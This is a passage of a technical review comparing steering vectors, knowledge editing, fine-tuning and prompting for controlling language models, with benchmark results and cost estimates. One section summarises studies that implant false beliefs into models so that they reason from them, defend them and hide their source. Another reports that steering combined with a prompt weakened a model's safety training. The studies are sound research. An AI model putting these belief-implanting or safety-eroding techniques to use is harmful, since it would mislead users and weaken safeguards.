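All sixteen rates rose, by between 4 and 48 points. As the strength increases, a typical answer shifts from one source to a mixture of both, and then to the other source. When asked how much alcohol is in a beer, Qwen first repeated the passage's figure of 1,612 grams, then wrote that the correct value should be 14 grams and not 1,612, and finally gave only 14 grams. The scoring counts the middle answer as a failure because it contains both figures, but many readers would find it the most useful of the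 three, since it also corrects the document's figure.

More evidence in the prompt can have a larger effect than the steering vector. When Lou and colleagues increased the strength of the evidence from 1 to 8 (presumably the number of supporting passages), the share of Llama's answers that followed the evidence rose from 49.4 to 73.5 percent without steering. The vector raised the share only to 55.5 percent without the extra evidence, and from 73.5 to 74.8 percent with it. The study didn't compare steering with a plain instruction such as "Answer only from the passage," so it doesn't show that steering works better than an instruction.

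Steering also lowered accuracy when there was no conflict. On questions that Llama answered perfectly without a passage, the same vector reduced accuracy to between 81 and 98 percent when the researchers steered toward stored knowledge, and to between 86 and 92 percent when they steered toward the passage. The first drop is odd because Llama was already answering these questions from stored knowledge, and it suggests that the vector does more than select a source.

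#### Does the direction work on other conflicts?

Lou and colleagues applied the NQ-Swap vector to four other sets of conflicts without recomputing it. For Llama, the share of stored answers rose from 15.8 to 83.9 percent on ParaConflict, where a passage might describe Michael Jordan's career in football, but only from 35.7 to 38.9 percent on CounterFact, another set of false statements. MemoTrap prompts require an unfamiliar ending to a familiar saying, such as "heavy" for "Absence makes the heart grow." Steering toward the prompt raised compliance with these instructions from 30.0 to 53.3 percent.

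The vector may mostly capture whether the prompt contains a passage. When the researchers computed it from irrelevant passages, which don't conflict with anything, it still raised the share of stored answers on ParaConflict from 15.9 to 74.0 percent. A vector computed from conflicting passages raised it to 86.5 percent in the same test.

They also tried the NQ-Swap vector on longer tasks. These are Llama's scores:

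| Task | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with deliberately false documents (RGB) | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Questions with realistic web pages (CRAG) | 23.7 | 25.8 |
| Memory of long conversations (LoCoMo) | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| Explicit instructions (IFEval) | 33.6 | 35.0 |

The only large gain is on false documents, which are similar to the conflicts that produced the vector. The IFEval result is hard to interpret because unsteered Gemma-2-9B passed only 29.2 percent of the prompts here, compared with 72.8 percent in the *DIAL* experiments, perhaps because the program cut answers off after 200 tokens. The paper also defines positive strengths as steering toward stored knowledge, but its examples from these tasks list positive strengths for answers that moved toward the document, without explanation.

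### Does a model use the direction by itself?

A strong push along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to choose between sources. Shih and colleagues tested this by swapping values that occur naturally. They took pairs of prompts that made the same claim with high and low authority, and found the direction *s* that separates the two kinds. They then gave each prompt its partner's value along that direction and left the rest of the activation alone:

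*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + (*z*<sub>partner</sub> − *z*) *s*, where *z* = *s* · *h*

Qwen followed the claim at very different rates in "definitely" and "rumor" prompts. Swapping the two prompts' values along the direction at eight layers shrank the gap by 68 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 percent in Llama and 30 percent in OLMo, while swapping along random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use the direction. But fully exchanging the two rates would be a 200 percent reduction, so even in Qwen the direction seems to account for only about a third of the effect.

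The directions did not transfer well between subjects. A direction learned from questions about what objects are made of closed 57 percent of the gap on those questions, while one learned from colors closed 9 percent. In another test, a direction learned from facts about countries separated high-authority from low-authority prompts about states almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer had very little effect on the answers. Being able to read a source preference from the activations therefore doesn't guarantee control over it.

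This looks less encouraging than the results of Lou and colleagues, but the two studies addressed different questions. Lou and colleagues could choose whatever strength worked best, whereas Shih and colleagues used only values that the model itself produces. A developer who adopts such a vector should still test it on the intended subject, because even the stronger steering barely worked on CounterFact.

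### Editing a stored fact

Source-selection methods do not give a model facts it lacks. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) cites evidence that activation steering works only when the model already knows the target fact. The paper's own method instead controls which parts of the prompt the model attends to. Developers have to change the model's weights to replace a fact without supplying a document.

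Early attempts started from the idea that feed-forward blocks work like a lookup table. Each neuron has a pattern that activates it (a key) and a column of weights that it then adds to the output (a value). A neuron might become active on "The capital of France is" and make "Paris" more likely. In 2022, Dai and colleagues identified "knowledge neurons" whose activity affected whether a model recalled particular facts. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME the same year, which rewrites a fact by editing one weight matrix. In simplified form, the edit is

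*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + (*v* − *W k*) *k*<sup>T</sup> / (*k*<sup>T</sup>*k*)

where *k* is the list of neuron activations when the model reads the subject, and *v* is the output that would lead to the new answer. It has the same form as a LoRA of rank 1, but a formula gives the final edit.

In the earlier three-neuron block, the activations (2, 1, 3) gave the output (8, −2). If *v* is (2, 1), the edit changes this output to exactly (2, 1). But it also affects any text whose activations overlap with *k*. For example, the output for the activations (2, 1, 0) changes from (2, 1) to about (−0.1, 2.1). ROME reduces this damage by accounting for which activations are common in ordinary text. Its successor MEMIT spreads thousands of edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit, from 2025, restricts edits to directions that should leave other knowledge unchanged.

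Niu and colleagues (2024) argued that the lookup-table view is at best an oversimplification. They found that the same methods could edit grammatical patterns as well as facts, and concluded that what the feed-forward weights store does not amount to knowledge. An edit might therefore change which word follows a phrase without changing what the model infers from the fact.

### How deeply does an implanted fact take hold?

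Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether models merely repeat an implanted fact or also reason from it and defend it. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F and not 350°F, in three ways:

- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 that another model wrote
- AlphaEdit, applied to many short statements of the fact and its background
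- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages

The first tests required the model to use the fact without being asked about it. For example, the model might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. It usually passed when the fact came from the prompt or the synthetic documents, unless the fact was blatantly false. It mostly failed with AlphaEdit, which often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others.

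A prompt got the model to reason from the fact without changing any weights, whereas editing the weights with AlphaEdit did not. This goes against what the split between parametric and non-parametric methods might suggest. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because its designers meant it for single statements and the researchers had to break a story of several paragraphs into pieces.

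Models given a fact in the prompt often gave it up when challenged. Slocum and colleagues challenged them by telling them to answer from common sense and first principles, or by having a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept the fact and sometimes tried to persuade the second model, and longer reasoning made little difference. They held absurd claims less firmly. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

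The researchers also trained classifiers to tell true from false statements by the model's activations. An ordinary classifier labeled most facts from the prompt and the synthetic documents as true. A stricter one, whose training examples included implanted facts, picked out most of the false ones. It missed the most plausible facts from synthetic documents, which were all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. But a difference in activations doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the synthetic documents had quirks that could also cause it, such as more words expressing surprise.

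#### Training a model to accept facts from its prompt

Training on synthetic documents requires a new run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any fact placed in a tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document. Afterward, they put a new fact in the tag and used the model normally.

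An answer counted as a success if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about facts outside the training set, the original model succeeded 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. The trained model also kept most of its ability to tell real things from invented ones, which models trained on a single false fact tended to lose. But it abandoned its facts more easily under pressure than those models did.

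The method is both parametric and non-parametric, since the prompt supplies the fact and the changed weights determine how the model treats it. Part of the improvement comes only from a change in how the model talks about its source. In a smaller test, the original model relied on the new fact in 30 percent of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8 percent of all answers. Sutradhar and Roger want to remove the citations because they study how models behave when they treat something false as true. A company that wants answers from its current price list would probably prefer a model that cites the list.

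## Which methods do best on the same tests?

Most experiments on steering compare a new method with a few older ones, on tasks that its inventors chose. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare many methods on the same tests. Prompting is at or near the top in three of them, and in the fourth it does best on one model but not on the other. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model uses the right source of knowledge, so their results apply only to style, topics and explicit instructions.

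### AXBENCH: prompts against training and vectors

AXBENCH, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, takes its targets from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It covers two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The test of each concept has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that include the concept, and the Gemma model writes 72 ordinary ones.
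2. Each method builds its intervention from these examples. For prompting, a language model writes a prompt from the concept's description alone.
3. The steered model answers ten everyday requests. Methods with an adjustable strength do this at 14 strengths.
4. Five of the requests determine the best strength, and the other five count toward the score.

The table shows overall scores out of 2 (the harmonic mean of target, relevance and fluency), averaged over the two layers.

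| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

On the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score about the same. On the larger one, prompting's score rises by half while the trained methods' scores barely change, presumably because the larger model is better at following written instructions. Full fine-tuning was tested on only the first 20 concepts because computing resources were limited.

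Prompting came first on AXBENCH, and LoReFT, a run-time method, came second. Wu and colleagues class LoReFT as fine-tuning, so the results are usually summarized as prompting first and fine-tuning second. But LoReFT trains a small change to the activations and leaves the model's weights alone. *On representation steering*, a July 2025 post by AXBENCH's lead author, explains that LoReFT makes this change at the tokens of the user's request. The methods that do change the weights came third and fourth.

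AXBENCH also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text, and finds that a method can detect a concept well but still steer poorly. A simple classifier trained on activations scored 0.94 for detection, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using its direction as a steering vector gave an overall steering score of only 0.10.

By July 2025, newer activation methods had narrowed the gap with prompting but not closed it. *On representation steering* also argues that vectors save too little computation to matter much, contrary to a common argument for using them. In a conversation of 4,096 tokens, a 400-token steering prompt adds about 0.24 percent to the computation for each new token, and a vector adds less. The post recommends comparing any new method with a prompt first.

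### Can better-chosen features close the gap?

The poor score of sparse-autoencoder features may be partly due to their labels, the automatically generated descriptions from which AXBENCH took its concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe single tokens and miss broader meanings.

*Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal from May 2026, labels features using posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag their posts with words such as "baseball." The procedure measures how much of each post activates a feature and checks how well this predicts the post's tags. It drops tags that have too few posts, as well as features that seem to have little influence on the output, then keeps the 50 best matches.

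On Gemma-2-9B, features from several forums then scored about as well as LoRA had in AXBENCH. They still scored below prompting, so the results don't fully support the claim in the paper's title that these features can outperform simple baselines.

Even the comparison with LoRA is doubtful. The LoRA score comes from the original AXBENCH concepts, and the new labels are simpler. Prompting also improved with the simpler labels, and LoRA might have too if it had been trained on them. The score for expressing the concept is more convincing evidence. On that score, the new labels closed most of the gap between features and prompts, so labels seem to explain a good part of the original failure on this model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the features didn't steer well even with the new procedure.

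The paper's examples also show that AXBENCH can give a high score to an answer few users would want. With the "alcohol" feature turned up, a model asked to say "good evening" in French answered "Bonsoir," then warned the user that drinking too much can be harmful. The answer scored 1.5 out of 2 because it was on topic, mentioned alcohol and was fairly fluent.

### SteerEval: from a broad aim to an exact word

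Xu and colleagues criticize AXBENCH for using feature descriptions as targets and for testing them on requests not written with the concept in mind. SteerEval, their benchmark from March 2026, starts from behaviors that someone might want. Its 72 goals cover language features, sentiment and personality, with eight goals at each of three levels of detail in each area. In one example, the broadest goal is to be enthusiastic, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most exact is to include the word "hooray."

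Each goal comes with 70 pairs of answers for training and 30 test questions, plus five more for choosing the steering strength. A language model rewrites the questions so their wording doesn't hint at the goal. The table shows overall scores out of 4 for Gemma-2-9B, averaged across the three areas.

| Method | Broad aim | Manner | Exact word | All goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
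| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Trained vector (RePS) | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |

For broad aims, the two vectors are as good as the prompts. For exact words, the difference-in-means vector does no better than leaving the model alone. (Xu and colleagues give its fall as 2.76 to 0.07 in their text. Those averages may include a fourth, separately built set of goals about reasoning.)

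The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, show the same collapse. On these models, prompts clearly lead on broad aims only when they include worked examples, which raised the overall score by about 0.3 on Qwen and 0.45 on Llama. A few examples gave most of the benefit. When the aim was exact words, adding more examples could hurt, perhaps because the model copied irrelevant details.

#### Why do vectors fail at exact words?

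Xu and colleagues suggest that broad goals give cleaner and more consistent directions inside the model. They compare this to David Marr's levels of analysis, a theory from cognitive science that separates what a system computes from how it does so, but the analogy doesn't explain how broad goals would produce such directions.

More concretely, a vector may suit tone better than a specific word because it pushes equally at every token. An enthusiastic answer is enthusiastic throughout, so a constant push can produce one. "Hooray" needs to appear only once, where it makes sense, but a vector makes it more likely everywhere. The word never appears if the push is too weak, and the text becomes incoherent if it is too strong. A prompt contains the word, so the attention blocks can copy it from the input when it fits.

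Averaging probably makes this worse. The two answers in each SteerEval pair are as similar as possible, so for an exact word they may differ at only a few tokens. If only one token in a 100-token answer differs, averaging activations over the whole answer shrinks that token's direct effect to a hundredth. A RePS vector does better because its training favors the answer that contains the word, but on Qwen and Llama it still scored only about 1 out of 4 on exact words.

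These results may also help explain the AXBENCH rankings. Xu and colleagues point out that many of its concepts are narrow, which favors prompts. Vectors would probably have ranked much higher on a benchmark with only broad goals.

SteerEval includes no fine-tuning or neuron methods. It is good evidence about prompts and vectors, but it doesn't show whether LoRA can learn to produce an exact word.

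### CLaS-Bench: choosing the language of an answer

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a particular language. It has 70 questions, each in 32 languages, with machine translations that native speakers corrected. For each target language, the model gets all 2,240 versions, so most questions are in a different language from the one it should answer in.

A program identifies the language of each answer, and a judge model rates the answer's relevance and coherence. The overall score, here out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the language score and the judge's rating. The prompts add a short sentence to the question, such as "Respond in German", written in English or in the target language.

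| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Prompt in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| Language neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 48.6 | 15.0 |

Difference-in-means vectors consistently beat all other methods only on Llama, although the abstract doesn't limit the claim to that model. On Aya, a multilingual model, both prompts beat both interventions.

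Llama's prompting scores are low partly because it rarely followed the instruction to answer in English. Only 3.7 percent of its answers to those prompts were in English, and since one question in 32 was already in English, the instruction hardly ever worked on the rest. Aya answered in English 89 percent of the time. A clearer instruction, or one in the system prompt, might have fixed Llama's failure, but the benchmark tests only the short instruction.

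On Llama, however, at least one of the prompts beat the vector in six languages, most of which have relatively little text for training models. In Georgian, the English prompt scored 80.3 and the vector 32.9. In Swahili, the prompt scored 83.8 and the vector 49.8. A model trained on little Swahili may not represent it clearly enough for averaging to find a good direction.

The neuron method does surprisingly well. It uses entropy to find the neurons for each language, then turns up the target language's neurons and switches off those of other languages. Doing both worked better than only turning up the target's neurons. Xie and colleagues had found that changing language neurons added very little, but their prompts already named the language. Together, the two studies suggest that changing these neurons can replace an instruction on some models but adds little when the prompt already includes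 one.

The comparison favors the interventions somewhat, because their layers and strengths seem to come from trials on the benchmark itself, while the prompts got no such tuning. The vector works best at layer 20 with a strength of 5 on Llama, but at layer 4 with a strength of 10 on Aya. Like SteerEval, *CLaS-Bench* leaves out fine-tuning.

### SteerScope: counting the side effects

The three benchmarks described so far evaluate only the steered answer. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, also measures what else steering changes. It tests 23 methods, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma-2 models and the same kind of concepts as AXBENCH. Of its 15 metrics, one measures the target effect, eleven measure side effects, one measures how well steering carries over to other languages, and two measure how much steering depends on the training data.

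The table shows results on English requests. Each figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Overall gain, 2B | Overall gain, 9B | Target gained, 9B | Relevance lost, 9B | Fluency lost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a model | 0.84 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Fixed prompt | 0.60 | 0.98 | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| PSR, every layer | 0.95 | 1.18 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
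| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| LoRA | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

Prompting no longer has the best overall score. PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate the effect of prompts on activations, beats it on both models. LoRA ranks fourth and full fine-tuning fifth on the smaller model, but they drop to ninth and tenth on the larger one. On the larger model, LoRA adds less of the target than the model-written prompt does and reduces relevance and fluency more.

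The two prompts differ from each other as much as many of the methods do. The fixed prompt is an instruction to include the concept even if it makes no sense. Gemma-2-9B followed it, which produced the highest target gain in the table but lowered relevance by a quarter of the scale.

#### The composite score

To add up the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each change by the range of its scale and take the average:

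composite = (*D*<sub>1</sub> + *D*<sub>2</sub> + … + *D*<sub>11</sub>) / 11

where each *D* is positive if steering made that measure worse. If fluency falls from 2 to 1.6 and nothing else changes, that *D* is 0.2 and the composite is only 0.018.

PSR's composite was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger one, which is a lot of damage for an average of eleven measures. Judging by the table, lost relevance and fluency make up only about a tenth of the total on the larger model. Most of the damage must therefore be in things that AXBENCH doesn't measure, such as mathematics, general knowledge and the handling of harmful requests.

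Several activation methods gained more of the target than the model-written prompt, but all of them also had a higher composite. Someone who wants a very strong effect may still prefer one of them. Within each adjustable method, stronger steering generally did more damage. Very weak steering sometimes improved an unrelated score slightly, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss.

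Giving all eleven measures equal weight is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues redrew the weights a million times. When the weights were fairly even, no method beat the prompt on both the target and side effects. When a few measures carried most of the weight, at least one method did in 11 percent of draws on the smaller model and 8 percent on the larger. For a developer who cares about only one or two abilities, the scores for those abilities are therefore a better guide than the composite. The check covered every method, so it is also evidence against LoRA and full fine-tuning as rivals to the prompt.

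#### Less data and other languages

The main experiments used 144 examples per concept. With only 24, LoRA's overall gain on Gemma-2-9B was 0.09, full fine-tuning's was 0.32, and PSR's was still 0.91. The model-written prompt gained 1.06 without any examples.

The prompt also worked well on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, keeping all of its English gain on the smaller model and 95 percent on the larger. LoRA kept 92 and 94 percent, full fine-tuning 68 and 83, and the difference-in-means vector 46 and 88. For most methods on the smaller model, the target appeared about as strongly as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than they did in English.

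### How far can one trust the rankings?

The evidence on fine-tuning is the weakest. In SteerScope, LoRA has a rank of only 4, acts on four layers and trains on the 72 answers per concept that contain the target, whereas Xu and Sheng used 10,000 samples to train a single style. SteerScope also tests LoRA and full fine-tuning at a single setting but gives most vectors the best of 14 strengths, even though a LoRA can be scaled with a multiplier too. Full fine-tuning covers just 20 concepts, of which the table above includes 13 for the smaller model and 15 for the larger.

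The training answers may also have hurt fine-tuning. AXBENCH and SteerScope both instructed the model that wrote these answers to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent." A model trained on such answers could learn to drift off topic, which would fit the large loss of relevance after full fine-tuning, though neither paper tested this.

Results for the same method can also vary between benchmarks. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the supervised steering vector scored only 0.001 in AXBENCH, but the same kind of vector gained 0.36 at that layer in SteerScope. The two teams used different training data and settings, so a low rank may reflect a particular implementation more than the method itself.

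Model judges also introduce errors. In *Steering LLMs?*, turning up a feature for ornithology produced a biography in which Walt Disney starts life as a "mousey-looking bird" and grows up among finches, but the judge gave it a concept score of zero. A small trial with Danish students found that they tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some scores, but it found no clear sign that the judge favored one kind of method. Errors that affect all methods equally would not change how the methods rank.

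All the models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. In AXBENCH, prompting gained the most when model size increased to 9 billion parameters, and newer models generally follow written instructions better. Prompting's lead on such targets has probably grown since, but none of the four benchmarks includes a current frontier model.

### Do weight changes beat prompts?

On these tests they don't, but only AXBENCH and SteerScope compare the two directly.

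| Benchmark | Prompts | LoRA or full fine-tuning | Neurons | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXBENCH | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| SteerEval | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| CLaS-Bench | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| SteerScope | Yes | Yes | One loosely related method | Yes |

In both comparisons, a model-written prompt beat LoRA by a wide margin on Gemma-2-9B and by a small one on Gemma-2-2B. All the targets could be described in a sentence, and the training was light. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works beat prompting at imitating the author's style, which is much harder to describe in a sentence. The benchmarks therefore support trying a prompt first for a tone or a topic, but they don't support ruling out fine-tuning for everything else.

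Whether a method is equivalent to a weight change also predicts little about its score. Adding a fixed vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, whether the vector comes from averaging or training. On Gemma-2-9B, the averaged difference-in-means vector gained 0.35 and the trained RePS vector gained 0.88. PSR, which has no equivalent bias because it varies its intervention from token to token, gained 1.18. Whether a method is trained explains more of these differences than whether it is parametric. Yang and colleagues found that trained interventions generally balanced target effects and side effects better than untrained ones.

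The four benchmarks can't show whether switching off neurons works better than fine-tuning, because none of them tests both properly. In SteerScope, the method closest to switching off neurons is AUSteer, which rescales selected parts of the activations. It barely changed the target score, by less than 0.01 on either model. *CLaS-Bench* got good results with language neurons, so neuron methods can work much better than AUSteer did, at least when the target is as distinct as a language.

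## How should one choose or combine methods?

Prompts do better on the benchmarks when the target can be described in a sentence, but the benchmarks don't measure what a method costs or whether a developer can use it. Developers often have to rule out methods because they lack the necessary access to the model, before they can compare quality.

### Who can use each method?

Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it. Steering vectors, neuron changes and sparse-autoencoder features require access to the model's activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model on hardware the developer controls. Fine-tuning requires the weights, unless the model's owner offers training as a service.

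Fine-tuning services can be discontinued. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and its remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Their fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base model, which it will do for GPT-4o on January 14, 2027. A prompt is easier to move, because the developer can send the same text to the replacement model and test it again.

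The methods also differ in how easily a developer can change the constraint for each user. A school that wants formal explanations for some classes and casual ones for others can change the prompt, or the steering vector and its strength, with each request. With LoRA, it can load a small file for each style, whereas full fine-tuning requires a complete copy of the model for each one.

### Eight criteria for comparing methods

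Ostermann and colleagues rate methods on eight criteria. In the table, + means the literature commonly demonstrates the property, − means it regularly reports a limitation or a high cost, and 0 means the evidence is mixed, limited or task-dependent.

| Criterion | Meaning | Prompt | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Averaged vector | Trained activation change | Autoencoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
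| Reliability | Similar inputs give stable results | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization | Works in settings absent from training | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | Leaves other behavior alone | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | Needs little computing to set up and run | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Data efficiency | Works with few or noisy examples | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
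| Composability | Combines with other changes without harm | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | Easy to apply and evaluate | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | Easy to undo or adjust | + | − | + | + | + | + |

The authors based these ratings on their reading of other people's papers, not on new experiments, and call them "indicative rather than definitive." They did not rate neuron deactivation.

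Some of the ratings look generous. Averaged vectors get a + for specificity partly because they lowered MMLU scores by only 2 to 4 percent, but MMLU is poor at detecting broken text. LoRA gets a + for composability in the appendix, but the main text says combining several LoRAs cleanly "remains challenging."

The data ratings are easier to quantify. According to a study that Ostermann and colleagues cite, an averaged vector needs about 80 to 100 pairs of contrasting examples, and more pairs add little. Training a sparse autoencoder can take billions of recorded activations, but anyone who uses a published one doesn't need to collect them.

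One recommendation is to choose a method by the scope of the change. Weight changes suit behavior that should be permanent and apply everywhere, prompts suit quick experiments and specific tasks, and activation changes suit temporary or conditional behavior. This is sensible, but it leaves out whether the method can express the constraint. For example, a required closing sentence might apply to only one request, but a steering vector would still be a poor way to produce it.

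### Several constraints at once

Prompts get a + for composability because a prompt can hold several instructions. This rating is generous, since compliance falls quickly as instructions accumulate. Vectors are just as easy to combine, but they interfere with each other when their directions overlap.

Suppose that, in a model with two activations, the direction for formality is (1, 0) and the direction for brevity is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1. Adding both at strength 1 gives

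(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8)

The push toward formality rises from 1 to 1.6 because the brevity vector also points partly toward formality. The push toward brevity is also 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.6. Adding both vectors could therefore ruin the text even if each strength was safe on its own. If the directions were at right angles, each push would stay at 1.

The overlap between directions doesn't predict every side effect. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found that steering Qwen3-32B toward toxicity also made its text more negative, but steering it toward negative sentiment didn't make the text noticeably more toxic. This makes sense, since insults are usually negative but negative text, such as bad news, often isn't insulting. A developer who combines vectors needs to test the combination as well as each vector separately.

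### What does a system prompt cost?

If a company puts a 400-token system prompt in front of a million requests, it adds 400 million input tokens. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens, so the prompt would cost $800.

Caching can greatly reduce this cost. The provider stores the model's intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. Cached Sonnet 5.5 tokens cost only $0.10 per million, but the shared text must be at least 512 tokens long, so a 400-token prompt is too short by itself. If the company adds 112 tokens of useful text, such as a worked example, a million requests cost about $51, roughly a sixteenth of the cost with the shorter prompt.

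Storing the text costs extra, at $2.50 per million tokens, and the cache expires after five minutes without use. Each new write costs about a tenth of a cent, so a thousand writes would add only about a dollar.

OpenAI gives a formula for deciding when to lengthen a prompt. Let *L* be the prompt's length, *M* the minimum length for caching and *N* the number of requests. Storing a token costs *w* times the normal price and reading it back costs *r* times. Measured in normally priced tokens, the two options cost

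short prompt: *N* × *L*

lengthened prompt: *M* × (*w* + (*N* − 1) × *r*)

For most of OpenAI's recent models, *M* is 1,024, *w* is 1.25 and *r* is 0.1. Lengthening the 400-token prompt cuts its cost from 400 million tokens to about 102 million over a million requests, but raises it from 800 tokens to 1,382 over two requests. The added text can also change the model's behavior, so the company should repeat its tests.

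Now suppose that a training run costs $500 and makes the prompt unnecessary. The table compares the options at Sonnet 5.5's prices.

| Option | One-time cost | Added cost over a million requests | Requests before training is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400-token prompt, no caching | None | $800 | 625,000 |
| 512-token prompt, cached | None | About $51 | About 9.8 million |
| Fine-tuning | $500 (assumed) | None | Not applicable |
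| Averaged vector | Running the model on about 200 short texts | Almost nothing | Not applicable |

The last two rows make their methods look better than they are. Changing the fine-tuned model's tone would require another training run, and the table assumes that this model costs the same per token as the original. Using a vector would require the company to switch from Claude to an open model, because customers can't change Claude's activations. Renting a server for that model could easily cost more than $51.

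The answers would probably cost more than a short system prompt. A million 300-token answers cost $3,000 at Sonnet 5.5's output price of $10 per million tokens. Cost is therefore seldom a good reason to drop a short prompt, though it might be for a prompt with thousands of tokens of examples.

### Do prompts and activation changes work better together?

Braun and colleagues tested the combination on summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and computed most of their vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. The vectors controlled topic, sentiment, reading level and toxicity.

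Combining a prompt with a steering vector gave stronger control than either alone, with a smaller change to the activations. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Gemma-3-12B's summaries reached about 0.5 with a positive prompt and a vector at strength 0.5. The vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to reach the same score.

Combining a prompt with a steering vector helps because the vector can then be weaker, and strong steering damaged the summaries. At strengths above 2, models began to invent facts that suited the tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. Adding a prompt doesn't prevent this damage. When Braun and colleagues steered a small Qwen model toward a topic at strengths above 1, its summaries lost more quality with the prompt than without it.

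The prompts in this study were a weak baseline because they added only a short phrase, such as a request for simple language, and included no examples. Even so, they matched the vectors on the larger models and barely affected quality. A more detailed prompt might have achieved some of what the combination did.

Combining a steering vector with a prompt can also weaken safety training. At moderate steering strengths, Llama-3.2-3B's summaries became much more toxic only when the vector was combined with a prompt asking for toxic language. A developer who adds a vector to a working prompt should therefore recheck that the model refuses harmful requests.

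In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit when they controlled the language of an answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. The steering vector was a single sparse-autoencoder feature for the target language. Each cell shows the percentage of answers in the right language, followed by the percentage that were also correct.

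| Method | German | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36 / 27 | 29 / 18 | 20 / 13 |
| Feature | 38 / 27 | 80 / 44 | 82 / 46 |
| Both | 84 / 60 | 95 / 64 | 96 / 55 |

The gains are large, but they come from a base model, which puts the prompt at a disadvantage. The researchers also tried three features for each language and reported the best, with only 100 questions per language. With an ordinary chat model, the feature would probably add much less.

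Prompting worked best on translation, an easier task. On Llama, the output was in German 100 percent of the time with a prompt, 97 percent with a feature and 80 percent with language neurons. With a feature, the translations were also mostly correct, but the model kept writing after them, often producing nonsense. The study didn't test prompts combined with neurons.

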